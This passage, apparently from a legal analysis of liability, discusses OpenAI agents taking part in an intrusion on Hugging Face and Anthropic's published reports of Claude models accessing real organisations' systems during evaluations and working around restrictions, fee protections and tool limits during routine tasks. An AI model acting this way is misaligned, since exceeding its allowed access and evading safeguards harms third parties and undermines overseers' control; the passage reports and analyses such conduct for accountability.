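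GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case, because OpenAI sells it and agents running on it took part in the intrusion. A claimant could call it a product with a dangerous tendency. OpenAI would answer that the agents in the test ran without the safeguards that customers get. The hundredfold fall would support this defence to a design claim, because it suggests that the commercial product already had the precaution, though in a negligence claim over the test it suggests that OpenAI left that precaution out. The defence would not cover customers who build their own agents on GPT-5.6 Sol with their own instructions, so a claimant would need to test the model as those customers use it.

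Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would not depend on whether a product was sold, but courts have traditionally limited it to physical harm, and Hugging Face lost control of data and credentials.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A fourth case, from January 2026, came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

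All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the open internet. Claude therefore did not have to break out of a sandbox, unlike OpenAI's agents. The error resembles a manufacturing defect more than a design defect, because the set-up departed from the plan. It also explains the open connection without a theory of emergence. Someone should have checked the connection, but the published account does not make clear how that responsibility was divided between the partner and Anthropic.

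The set-up error gave the models an opportunity, but they used it in worse ways than Anthropic had expected from its earlier checks. The false statement about a simulation partly excuses the models for treating real systems as part of the exercise. It also makes these cases weaker evidence than OpenAI's of what a model will do when it knows the target is real.

The companies noticed different things, which matters for moral blame. OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the tests go on. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, so its case is closer to that of the founder of Birch, who never looked. Anthropic's ignorance excuses it only if a careful developer would not have checked sooner whether models in a supposedly sealed test were reaching real addresses, and that is an ordinary check. To its credit, Anthropic searched widely once it had a reason to and published what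 it found, including that its first search had failed.

A later report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), weakens OpenAI's claim that this kind of behaviour took a rare combination of circumstances. It describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a token or fee that protected data, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The cases it details came from tasks unrelated to hacking, such as web searches and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Most involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the restriction when it should stop.

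Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four earlier incidents, so the report does not show that a mass attack was likely. The report also came out three months after the attack on Hugging Face, so it could not have warned OpenAI. But developers now know that a model may get round a restriction during routine work, without a hacking test or a message board. Anthropic switched off live internet access in its internal tests until it could check its security and monitoring. It thinks that stating clearly what the model was allowed to do might have prevented some of the failures. But customers give agents vague tasks every day, so a developer that relies on clear instructions for safety should expect the same failures in use.
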